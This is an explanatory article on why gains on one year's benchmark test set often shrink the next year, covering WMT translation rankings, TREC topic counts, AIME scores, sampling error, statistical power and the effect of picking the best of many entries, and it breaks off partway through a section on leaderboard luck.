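# Why gains on one year's benchmark test set can fail to hold the next year

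## Annual test sets and what a gain on one of them means

Researchers usually judge an AI system by its score on a test set, a collection of questions or examples that developers keep out of the system's training data. In machine translation, text retrieval and a few other fields, organisers put together a new test set every year and score all entrants on it. These evaluations help researchers see which methods work best, but a method that leads on one year's set often keeps only part of its lead on the next, and sometimes loses all of it.

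Luck accounts for some of the gain that disappears the next year, since a small set of questions may happen to suit one system. People also report the best of many results, tune systems on the questions later used to score them, or train on text that contains those questions. The new questions may also differ in kind from the old ones. Still, many methods that won on an old set keep winning on a new one, and it is hard to tell from a single year's table how much of a lead will last.

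### What a test score stands for

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic method. Researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. They justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this custom the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

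Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a study of image recognition, set out formally what the score is a substitute for. Let D be the whole population of examples of some kind. Researchers want to know the error rate of a system f over all of D, written L_D(f). Nobody can measure that, so they draw a finite test set S from D and count mistakes:

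L_S(f) = (number of examples in S that f gets wrong) / (number of examples in S)

Researchers then use L_S, the loss of model f on the test set S, to estimate L_D, its expected loss on the distribution D. Apart from chance error, the estimate is sound as long as nobody used S to build or choose f.

### A year in the translation campaign

In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) use "shared task" to mean a community-run competition in which teams submit systems to solve a given problem. They note that other fields call these challenges, benchmarks or evaluation campaigns. They counted 67 shared tasks at three language-processing conferences in 2020.

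The Conference on Machine Translation, still called WMT because it began as a workshop, has run a shared translation task every year since 2006. Every participant translates the same test set. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann et al., 2016) reports that from 2009 the organisers created the set for the task by collecting news articles in several languages and translating them into the others. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) invited teams to the 21st round in March 2026.

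The cycle opens with rules and material. WMT (2026) settled most details of that year's round in February, listed training text to download, and suggested using past years' test sets as development sets. A development set contains examples with known answers, which builders use to compare versions of their own system before they enter it. The new test set was scheduled for release on 18 June, with translations due on 2 July, so entrants had two weeks to translate documents they had not seen before.

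*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports 96 submissions from 36 teams, to which the organisers added 24 systems, most of them large language models. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored the passage from 0 to 100, and a system's score was its average over passages. The organisers sorted the systems by score and ran a statistical test on pairs of them, passage by passage, to see which gaps were larger than chance would produce. WMT rankings have allowed ties since 2013, and systems that the test could not separate share a range of ranks. In English to Italian, for example, four systems with scores between 78.7 and 79.4 all hold ranks 1 to 4.

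The meaning of a gain also depends on who or what does the scoring. Before the human judgements came in, WMT's organisers issued a provisional ranking based on automatic metrics, which are programs that estimate the quality of a translation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might favour systems that use similar programs to choose among their own candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for every language pair but one. Human annotators preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. For Egyptian Arabic, they gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. The organisers suspect that this happened because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used automatic metrics as a training signal. WMT announced that it would not publish a provisional ranking for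 2026.

Once the results are out, the organisers release the source texts, the human reference translations, the entries and the judgements, and other researchers use the set in their own papers. For example, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry, in which language models write eight successive versions of each translation and a language model then picks the best by comparing them in pairs. To choose the judge, the team took 198 English–Chinese and 200 English–Russian texts from the 2025 set, with the human scores, and measured how closely each of 14 candidate judges reproduced the human order. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from 1 (the two orders agree completely) to -1 (one order reverses the other). On Chinese, the best conventional metric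 reached 0.05, and the judge they chose, Gemini 3.5 Flash without extra reasoning, reached 0.22.

The four strongest judges were close, scoring between 0.21 and 0.23 on Chinese, and their order changed with the language. GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning came fourth on Chinese and tied for first on Russian. Wu and colleagues also considered cost when choosing a judge. They used the 2025 set as a development set, as WMT recommends. But any score for their pipeline on the 2025 texts includes the benefit of having chosen the judge on those texts, while its score on the 2026 texts does not.

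Other annual evaluations work in much the same way. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, gives entrants new search topics and has assessors judge whether the documents each system returns are relevant. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, has two new papers each year, each with 15 questions that have whole-number answers. AI developers use them to score language models.

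### Gains, and why difficulty drops out of them

A gain is the difference in score between a new method and the system researchers compare it with, on the same test set. In English to Russian translation in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 80.2, a gain of 3.2 points for Gemini. The test set must be the same because difficulty can change from year to year. The 2025 organisers chose documents because a program had rated them hard to translate, so a system that scored lower than in 2024 had not necessarily become worse.

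Comparing gains gets around much of this. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, a group that includes several WMT organisers, model the score r of system m on item x as a sum:

r(x, m) = q(m) + d(x) + ε(x, m)

Here q(m) is the quality of the system, d(x) reflects how hard the item is, and ε is random noise. Now take two systems, A and B, on the same item and subtract:

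r(x, A) − r(x, B) = q(A) − q(B) + ε(x, A) − ε(x, B)

The difficulty d(x) cancels out of the gain. If a new year's set is harder for both systems by the same amount, both scores fall and the gain doesn't change.

Real systems' scores don't fit the sum exactly, because some material suits one system more than another. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GemTrans, a system adapted from a smaller open model, both scored 79.4 in English to Italian, but Gemini led by 42.8 points in English to Icelandic. Gemini's gain over GemTrans therefore depends on which languages are tested, and WMT changes the languages. It marked 11 of the 23 translation directions for 2026 as new.

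A system's score also depends partly on luck in training. A random seed fixes random choices such as which examples go into which batch, so the same recipe with another seed yields a slightly different system and score. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025), a paper on predicting the properties of molecules, accounts for this by training every model several times with different seeds, scoring each copy on one fixed test set, and counting as winners all models that a statistical test cannot tell from the best. Researchers who reuse a trained system the next year keep the effect of its seed, whereas retraining it with a new seed can raise or lower the score.

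### The four parts of a gain

For a given pair of systems, the gain in year t splits into four parts:

**G(t) = g + a(t) + e(t) + b(t)**

G(t) is the gain that researchers observe in year t. The lasting gain, g, is the average gain they would see over many future years' test sets. The term a(t) is the gain on all possible questions of the kind the organisers used in year t, minus g, so it depends on that year's material. It would be zero if the sum in Zouhar and colleagues' model held exactly. Sampling error, e(t), is the chance difference between the gain on the finite test set and the gain on all questions of that kind, and it tends to shrink as the set grows. Both a(t) and e(t) can be positive or negative, and both average to zero over many years.

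The remaining term, b(t), is the change in score that comes from using that year's set to select, tune or train a model, and it is usually positive. If a team scores twenty versions and reports the best, luck has probably raised that version's score, and b(t) includes the average size of that effect. Teams that let earlier scores on a set guide their later designs risk adaptive overfitting, where a system improves on those questions but not on similar ones. Contamination, where the training data contains the questions or answers, lets a model answer from memory. Keeping the questions secret only partly solves these problems. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that once test scores guide the choice of model, the model and the test set are no longer independent, so the usual bounds on chance error no longer apply directly, even if no developer has read a question.

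The closest precedent for this split comes from Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt two famous image test sets by repeating the original procedure and then asked why systems made more errors on the new versions. With S and S′ for the old and new sets, and D and D′ for the populations behind them, they write:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

They call the brackets, in order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalization gap. The identity is for one system's error rate, but writing it out for two systems and subtracting shows how a gain changes from one set to the other. The distribution gaps then give the change in a(t), and the generalization gaps give the sampling error on the new set. The adaptivity gaps contain both e(t) and b(t) for the old set, because luck and tuning can't be separated using a single score.

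In the following year the same two systems meet a new set, and the gain becomes

G(t+1) = g + a(t+1) + e(t+1) + b(t+1)

Only g carries over. The material and the sampling error come afresh, and if nobody has seen the new set, b(t+1) is close to zero. WMT's organisers work to keep it there: for 2025 they took news articles from February of that year and social media posts from March and April, to reduce the overlap with text on which the systems had already trained. Subtracting the second year from the first gives the size of the fall:

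G(t) − G(t+1) = [a(t) − a(t+1)] + [e(t) − e(t+1)] + b(t)

Over every method ever tried, the two bracketed terms would average zero and b(t) would account for the whole fall. But researchers follow up only the methods that did well, and these are more likely than not to have had favourable material and a favourable draw of questions. For these methods a(t) and e(t) are positive on average, so the gain tends to shrink the next year even where b(t) is zero.

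All this assumes that the two systems stay the same, but a team may enter a different system the next year. The Amsterdam group entered WMT in 2025 with a 12-billion-parameter open model that it had trained further for translation. Its 2026 entry relies on commercial models and involves no training. The group's places in the two rankings are therefore very weak evidence of how well either method holds up from one year to the next.

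### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented case, that translation system A beats system B by 3 points in one year and by half a point in the next. The parts might be these:

| Part | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain, g | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| That year's material, a | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Sampling error, e | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Inflation, b | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Observed gain, G | 3.0 | 0.5 |

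In the first year the organisers chose many legal texts, which A handles well, and the passages they drew happened to favour it further. A's builders had also scored several versions on the set and reported the best. In the second year the builders submitted the same system to an unseen set with fewer legal texts and a slightly unlucky draw of passages. Of the 2.5-point fall in A's gain, 0.7 came from the change of material, 1.2 from sampling error and 0.6 from having reported only the best-scoring version in the first year. A is still the better system by one point, twice the gain measured in the second year.

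If the builders had scored only one version, b would have been zero in the first year. If the draw of passages had also added 1.5 points instead of 0.9, the observed gains would again be 3.0 and 0.5. A smaller gain next year therefore does not by itself show overfitting, because a team that tuned on the test set and a team that did not can get the same two gains.

One pair of results can't show whether a drop in accuracy came from tuning on the old test set or from changes in the test material. Recht and colleagues compared many systems from about a decade of research. If tuning on the old images had caused the drop, the later systems should have dropped the most because they had been through more rounds of tuning, but they dropped less than the early ones.

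## Chance error in small test sets

Sampling error, the part of a gain that comes from which questions happened to be in the test set, is the easiest part to estimate from a single year's results. It depends on how many questions the set contains and how often the two systems' answers differ. For many of the mathematics contests that developers use to test language models, the error bars are wider than the reported gains.

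### The error in one score

Suppose a system has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average value is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Accuracy on n questions is the mean of n such values. If the questions are independent draws, the variance of the mean is p(1 − p) divided by n. The standard error, the typical distance between the score and p, is the square root of that:

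SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of test sets give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p. Researchers don't know p, so they substitute the observed accuracy and call the resulting range a 95% confidence interval. For a system that scores 90% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.09/30), or 5.5 points, and the interval is ±11 points. On 3,000 questions it is about ±1 point. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions makes it only ten times narrower.

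The formula is rough for small sets and high scores. For 27 right answers out of 30, it gives 90% plus or minus 11 points, a range that goes above 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives roughly 74% to 97%.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Laying two such intervals side by side usually overstates the doubt about which system is better, because both systems answered the same questions and a hard set pulls both scores down. A paired comparison removes that shared luck. It sorts the questions into those that both systems got right, those that both got wrong, those that only A got right and those that only B got right. Write w_A and w_B for the shares of questions that only A and only B got right. The gain is w_A − w_B, and its standard error is

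SE of the gain = √( [w_A + w_B − (w_A − w_B)²] / n )

If two systems score 90% and 88% on 2,000 questions and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right on about 20% of the questions, and the standard error of the 2-point gain will be 1.0 point. Systems that share training data and methods tend to fail on the same questions. If exactly one is right on only 10% of the questions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

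If the two systems are equally good, each question on which they disagree is like a fair coin toss. The sign test's p-value is the chance that these tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Language researchers call the sign test McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes as the standard way to compare classifiers on paired data.

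Suppose two systems disagree on seven questions and A wins five of them. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and the probability of five or more heads in seven tosses is 29/128, or 0.23. B could have won by the same margin, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.45. Two equally good systems that disagree on seven questions would split them at least this unevenly almost half the time.

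By the same calculation, a net gain must be at least six questions to be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. If A wins five questions and loses none, p is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06. Six wins and no losses give 0.03. With one loss, A needs eight wins, a net gain of seven. Six questions are 20 points on a 30-question set, so a 15-point lead on one year's AIME is not significant by this test, whichever questions each model got right.

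McNemar's test also has an approximate version that suits large test sets. It divides the squared difference between the two win counts by the number of disagreements, and the difference counts as significant if the result is above 3.84. On a small set, a 4–0 split would count as significant (16/4 = 4), even though four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight.

### How many questions a real gain needs

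A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two systems are equal, since the set may simply be too small to tell them apart. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real gain of a given size, and researchers often treat 80% as the least they should accept. For a paired comparison the number of questions needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × disagreement rate / gain²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold. The 0.84 is the extra margin, in standard errors, needed for a real gain to pass that threshold four times out of five. If two systems disagree on 10% of questions and one is really 2 points better, n is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 2,000 questions. Detecting a real gain of 1 point would take nearly 8,000. On 30 questions, the exact sign test would detect the 2-point gain about 0.3% of the time.

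A comparison of gains between two years includes chance error from both test sets. If two nearly equal systems disagree on 10% of questions, the standard error of the gain on a 30-question set is 5.8 points, and the standard error of the change in the gain between two such sets is 8.2 points. The gain can therefore move by 16 points in either direction from one year to the next even if neither the systems nor the kind of question changes. With 2,000 questions a year, it can move by 2 points in either direction.

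Low power also inflates the gains that do reach statistical significance. Card and colleagues imagine a case in which 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system, B, to another. A survey of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a survey of 25 would detect it about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 have to choose B for p to fall below 0.05, so every significant result in B's favour shows a preference of at least 72%, above the true 65%. After such a result, a repeat survey will probably show a smaller preference, even if the first was run correctly.

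If two models disagree on 10% of the questions in a 500-question test set, an observed gain must be about 2.8 points or more to be significant. When the real gain is 2 points, a gain that large will appear about 29% of the time. If researchers publish only the significant results, each published gain is at least 0.8 points too high, and the gain measured on the next year's set will on average be lower by at least that much.

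### Power in language research

Card and colleagues estimated power by simulation, which works for significance tests too complicated for a formula. The researcher assumes a true gain and a level of noise, generates thousands of artificial test sets from these assumptions, runs the planned test on each, and calculates the share in which it finds a significant gain in the right direction.

They applied this to GLUE, a group of English language-understanding tests that was then the main benchmark for language models. They used the test answers of ten strong models, supplied by GLUE's creators, to estimate how often a new model and the previous best would give the same outcome on a question. From that they estimated the smallest gain each test set could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

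| Test set | Task | Examples | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is favourable | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | Same as RTE, several genres | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
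| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what the set could reliably detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues predicted whether each claimed improvement would have been significant. About 51% would have been, and only 46% had adequate power.

Translation needs a different calculation because the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, is computed over a whole set of sentences rather than for each one. Card and colleagues used a test that swaps two systems' outputs for a random subset of sentences and recomputes the difference in BLEU. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. For four pairs of English–German systems on the WMT sets of 2016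 to 2019, they measured how much each single swap moved the score, and used those figures in their simulation. A set of 2,000 sentences, typical for WMT, had about 75% power to detect a gain of 1 BLEU point, which is close to adequate, but its power to detect smaller gains was well short of adequate.

Studies that ask people to rate the output of language systems were less able to detect small differences. Of 117 comparisons in papers from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 or fewer items, and the most common design had three people rate each item. At the noise level Card and colleagues found in most of the rating data they examined, a study with 100 items and three raters per item can reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

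When two sets of questions are large and come from the same source, almost the whole gain on one carries over to the other. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, has one set for development and a hidden set of 8,862 questions for testing. Card and colleagues compared the gains on the two sets for every pair of systems on the leaderboard and found a correlation of 0.99.

### How many topics a retrieval test needs

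The sample size in a retrieval experiment is the number of search topics. A TREC collection usually has 50, and although assessors may judge thousands of documents, each system gets only one score per topic. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* identifies the choice of topics as the main source of random noise in these experiments.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about how many topics a test set needs. *A few good topics* quotes a 1976 judgement by Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen that fewer than 75 topics are of little use, 250 are usually acceptable and 1,000 are sometimes needed. It also reports a 1998 experiment by Justin Zobel in which results on 25 topics predicted fairly well how systems would compare on another 25. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, advised using many more than 50 queries to measure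 precision in the first ten documents, the share of those ten that are relevant.

In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used past TREC results to estimate how often a different set of topics of the same size would reverse which of two systems scored higher, depending on the gap between their scores. They measured this directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger ones. The error rates were larger than they had expected.

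Voorhees and Buckley's best-known figure concerns mean average precision (MAP), a score from 0 to 1. For one topic, average precision takes the precision at each relevant document as a reader goes down the list and averages those values. MAP is the mean of average precision over all topics. Voorhees and Buckley concluded that, on 50 topics, two systems need a MAP gap of 0.05 to 0.06 before researchers can be 95% confident that another 50 topics would put them in the same order. Even the gap between first and tenth place can be smaller than that. Bekir Taner Dinçer reports in *Design of information retrieval experiments* (2013) that the best of 29 automatic runs in TREC's sixth year scored 0.216 and the tenth best 0.173.

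Each run's MAP is uncertain because its scores vary from topic to topic. Across those 29 runs, the average MAP was 0.138, and the standard deviation of a run's scores across topics was about 0.175. With 50 topics, that gives each run's MAP a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 either way.

Comparing two systems topic by topic makes a difference between them easier to detect, but how much easier varies widely from pair to pair. Dinçer used the standard deviation of each pair's per-topic differences to calculate how many topics the pair would need for 95% confidence, and found a range of 10 to 722. Systems that use similar methods do well and badly on the same topics, so a small gap between them can be detected with fewer topics. With 50 topics, a gap of 0.035 was enough on average.

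Figures like these are thresholds for significance, and detecting a gap reliably requires the true gap to be larger. If the true gap equals the threshold, the observed gap falls short of it about half the time. To reach significance 80% of the time, the true gap must be about 1.4 times the threshold, or 0.07 for a threshold of 0.05. This agrees with a separate power analysis by William Webber and colleagues, cited by Dinçer, which found that 50 topics are enough to reliably detect only true MAP differences of at least 0.06 to 0.08.

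Judges also add noise. At TREC 2002, three assessors independently judged each answer that systems gave to 500 questions. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, ranked all the entries by each assessor's judgements and compared the results with the official ranking. The average Kendall's tau was 0.93, so the rankings were very similar, but 177 pairs of entries changed places. Only four of those pairs differed by 0.05 or more on the official score, which runs from 0 to 1, and no pair that differed by 0.07 or more changed places. Voorhees advised readers to treat close scores as ties.

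TREC's organisers still use the 2002 method. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees (2020) applied it to TREC-COVID, a 50-topic test of searching the pandemic literature. She plotted how often pairs of systems swapped places as the number of topics grew, and judged the collection stable.

### Running the model again, and drawing other questions

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it generates words partly at random. Testers often ask each question several times and average the results, which reduces this variation but not the chance error that comes from using a small set of questions.

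Let p_i be the chance that a model solves problem i. If testers draw N problems and collect K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

Var(p_i) / N + mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / (N × K)

The left-hand term reflects chance in which problems the set contains, and the right-hand term reflects chance in the model's answers to them. Raising K shrinks only the right-hand term. A tester who asks the same 20 problems a thousand times each will know very precisely how the model does on those problems but will still be unsure how it would do on 20 others.

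*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on new mathematics contests soon after each one takes place, with four answers to every question. Its confidence intervals treat each answer as a separate trial, so a model that gets a proportion p of its answers right, on N questions with K answers each, has a variance of p(1 − p)/(N × K). The paper also uses problems from Project Euler, a website of problems that people solve by writing programs. On the 20 most recent of these, GPT-5 was correct in 55% of 80 attempts, with a published interval of ±10.9 points.

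Whether that interval is right depends on how GPT-5's successes fell. If it had the same 55% chance on every problem, then 80 answers really are 80 independent trials. If it always solved 11 of the problems and always failed the other nine, the repeated answers add nothing. The sample is then 20, and the interval for other problems of the same kind is ±21.8 points, twice as wide. The truth lies somewhere between. Testers can write it as

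variance = p(1 − p)/(N × K) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same problem, 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With ρ at 0.5 the interval would be about ±17 points.

The published interval is too wide, however, for judging how much the score would change in a rerun on the same problems. If GPT-5 always solved the same 11 problems, its score would not change at all.

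Balunovic and colleagues checked how much scores vary between reruns. They collected 100 solutions to each problem from each of four models and split them into 25 scores per model, each based on four answers per problem. On HMMT, a Harvard and MIT student contest, the 25 scores lay close together, which, as they argue, supports averaging over four runs. But all 25 scores used the same problems, so the result can't show how far scores would move on the next contest.

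### Questions that rise and fall together

Four answers to one problem are an extreme case of correlated examples, but different questions can be correlated too. If a set holds many questions of nearly the same form, a model gets most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it has learned to solve that form. The formula above still applies, with K as the number of questions in each group. Suppose a 1,000-question set has 50 templates with 20 questions each, and the correlation within a template is 0.3. The variance is then 6.7 times what the simple formula gives, so the set is about as informative as 150 independent questions.

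Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured how strong such links can be. They worked mainly on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model ten times with different random seeds and scored every copy on ordinary test sets and on special sets that researchers had built to probe a particular weakness. They then split the variance of accuracy into two sums:

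Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(C_i, C_j), the second sum running over all pairs i < j

C_i is 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. The variance of C_i measures how much the model's correctness varies on example i, and the covariance of C_i and C_j measures how much its correctness on examples i and j varies together.

The standard deviation of BERT's accuracy was 0.24 points on MNLI, an ordinary test set, and 3.76 points on a set of questions about numbers. The second figure would have been 0.33 points if results on the number questions had been independent of one another, so nearly all the instability came from questions whose results varied together. The variance was about 130 times what independent results would have produced. After an adjustment for the sizes of the two sets, RoBERTa's accuracy was 27 times as unstable on the number questions as on MNLI.

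Rules and templates seem to be responsible for the instability. Researchers had generated the most unstable sets largely by filling in fixed sentence patterns. HANS, for instance, contains many sentences about lawyers, authors, senators and tourists. When Zhou and colleagues mapped the correlations between its examples, the strong ones formed blocks that matched the templates. In another collection, made up of number questions, BERT's standard deviation was 0.66 points on the part taken from real texts and 3.47 on the part generated by artificial rules.

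Zhou and colleagues varied the training seed and kept the questions fixed, so their figures are not estimates of how much a score would change on new questions, though the same cause applies to new questions. If a new year's test set uses new templates, the number of templates matters more than the number of sentences made from them, and a confidence interval based on the number of sentences will be too narrow.

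### Near the ceiling

When two systems both score high, they can differ on only a few questions. One system can beat another only on questions the other got wrong, and the sign test needs at least six such wins for a significant difference. So no system, even a perfect one, can do significantly better than a system that makes fewer than six mistakes. This applies to any system with at least 25 right answers out of 30 (83%) or 55 out of 60 (about 92%).

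Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard combines the 2024 and 2025 papers, 60 questions in all, and runs each model eight times on every question. In April 2026 its top twelve models scored between 95.4% and 98.1%, a spread of 13 answers out of 480, or fewer than two questions' worth. The twelfth model missed the equivalent of 2.75 questions, so even a perfect score would not have been a statistically significant improvement. Repeating each question reduces the noise from rerunning, but the test still has only 60 questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

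Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the same pattern in 60 text-based tests of language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest anyone has reached. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error and near 0 when it is much larger. By their threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated.

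The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. Some sets are thousands of times larger than others, and to keep these from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself. A set of 10,000 questions therefore counts as 100. If its best model scores 90% and its fifth 88%, the index is 0.82 and the set is classed as saturated. By the ordinary formula, the same gap is 4.5 standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. When Akhtar and colleagues reran the analysis with the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the index's five categories. Small sets do lose their power to separate systems, since this follows from the arithmetic, but the share of benchmarks that have done so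 is much less certain.

The share of test sets that were saturated rose with age, from 43% of those released in the past two years to 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Hidden test questions made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 sets had them.

### Why small contests can still rank systems

Balunovic and colleagues argue that mathematics contests, which rank people using a few dozen questions, can also rank models. For each pair of models, they ran a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' results on individual answers and checks how often the swapped results differ by at least as much as the real ones. For right-or-wrong answers from a single contest, this amounts to the sign test. A model's rank interval runs from one plus the number of models significantly better than it to the total number of models minus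 the number significantly worse.

On the 30-question 2025 AIME, nine of 51 models, with scores from 90% to 95%, had rank intervals that included first place. Lower down, the contest separated models easily. GPT-4o scored 12%, and its interval covered only 50th place. No top-nine model's interval extended below 18th. Averaging four contests, with 130 questions in total, narrowed GPT-5's interval from 1–9 to 1–4, and only four of the listed models still had intervals that included first place. Pooling results from several years narrows the intervals in the same way.

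Like the Project Euler interval, these intervals are too narrow, because the test treats the four answers to a problem as separate pieces of evidence instead of counting each problem once. The International Mathematical Olympiad has only six problems, and Balunovic and colleagues urge caution when comparing models with similar scores on it.

The better evidence comes from contests that share no questions, since a ranking that was mostly luck on one would not reappear on another. Balunovic and colleagues compared model rankings across contests using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, measures how closely two rankings agree. Every correlation between the AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, a contest at Carnegie Mellon University, was above 0.8. Thirty or forty questions were enough to reproduce most of the order on a different exam written by different people.

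Much of that agreement comes from the wide range of models, whose AIME scores ran from 3% to 95%. With gaps that large, almost any set of questions ranks the models in a similar order. The twelve strong models in the main comparison all scored at least 83% on the AIME, and among them the published AIME and HMMT scores have a correlation of about 0.63. GLM 4.5 came second among the twelve on the AIME and eighth on HMMT. Across all the models tested, GPT-5 came first on the AIME and CMIMC, Grok 4 came first on HMMT, and o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp tied for first on the Brown University contest.

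## Picking the best of many entries

The error bars for a comparison of two systems assume that the two were chosen before anyone saw the scores. In an annual evaluation, dozens of teams enter and readers look at whichever system scored highest. In a large field, that system's score usually reflects luck as well as quality, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next year's questions.

### Twenty equal systems

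Suppose 20 teams enter systems that are exactly equally good. Each has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and the test set has 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.26 points, so the scores scatter around 80%. If the systems' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average lie 1.87 standard errors above the centre:

expected winning score = 80 + 1.87 × 1.26 ≈ 82.4

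The winner seems to be 2.4 points better than the average entry, although it is no better than any of them.

The next year the same 20 systems answer 1,000 new questions. Last year's winner still has an 80% chance on each one, so its expected score is 80% and its expected lead over the average of the others is zero. It has one chance in 20 of winning again, so some other system will probably come first, also with about 82.4%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If people pick something because one measurement of it was extreme, its next measurement will usually be closer to the average. Nobody in this example had seen the questions in advance or used earlier scores to improve a system.

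The selection effect is the amount by which luck inflates the winner's score, and it grows slowly with the number of entries. On the same 1,000 questions, it would be 0.7 points for the better of two equal systems, 1.9 for the best of ten, 3.2 for the best of 100 and 4.1 for the best of 1,000. It is part of the sampling error, e(t), when separate teams enter and readers pick the winner, and part of the inflation, b(t), when one team reports the best of its own versions.

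Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) give an extreme case in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*. A program that guesses 20 coin tosses has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. If 1,000 such programs enter a contest, there is an 18% chance that at least one scores that well, and its builders might believe they can predict coin tosses.

The selection effect can also hide real progress. Møllersen and Holsbø consider 1,000 independent systems, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 3,000 questions. The best score among them is expected to be 91.7%. A new system with a true accuracy of 91.1% is better than all of them, but it has only about a 10% chance of reaching that score.

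### Why the effect is smaller in practice

Because real systems tend to fail on the same questions, the luck in each score has a shared part, which raises or lowers all the scores together, and a part of its own. Only the second part can decide who wins. If the correctness of any two systems on a question has correlation ρ, the second part has a standard deviation of

SE × √(1 − ρ)

In the example of 20 systems, a ρ of 0.5 lowers the winner's expected excess from 2.4 points to 1.7. If all the systems failed on the same questions, their scores would be identical and none could win by luck.

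Differences in quality between systems also shrink the effect, because weak systems rarely win even when they are lucky. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated both influences with their 1,000 systems. Setting the correlation to 0.36, a value they derived from published figures on how often strong image classifiers agree, reduced the winner's excess from 1.7 points to 1.4. Spreading the systems' true accuracies over a range of 2.5 points instead reduced it to 1.3, and both changes together reduced it to 1.0.

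Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on real leaderboards of language models. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, for which they had 173 entries. They drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked the entries on that sample and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the results and scaled the average to the full 500 tasks.

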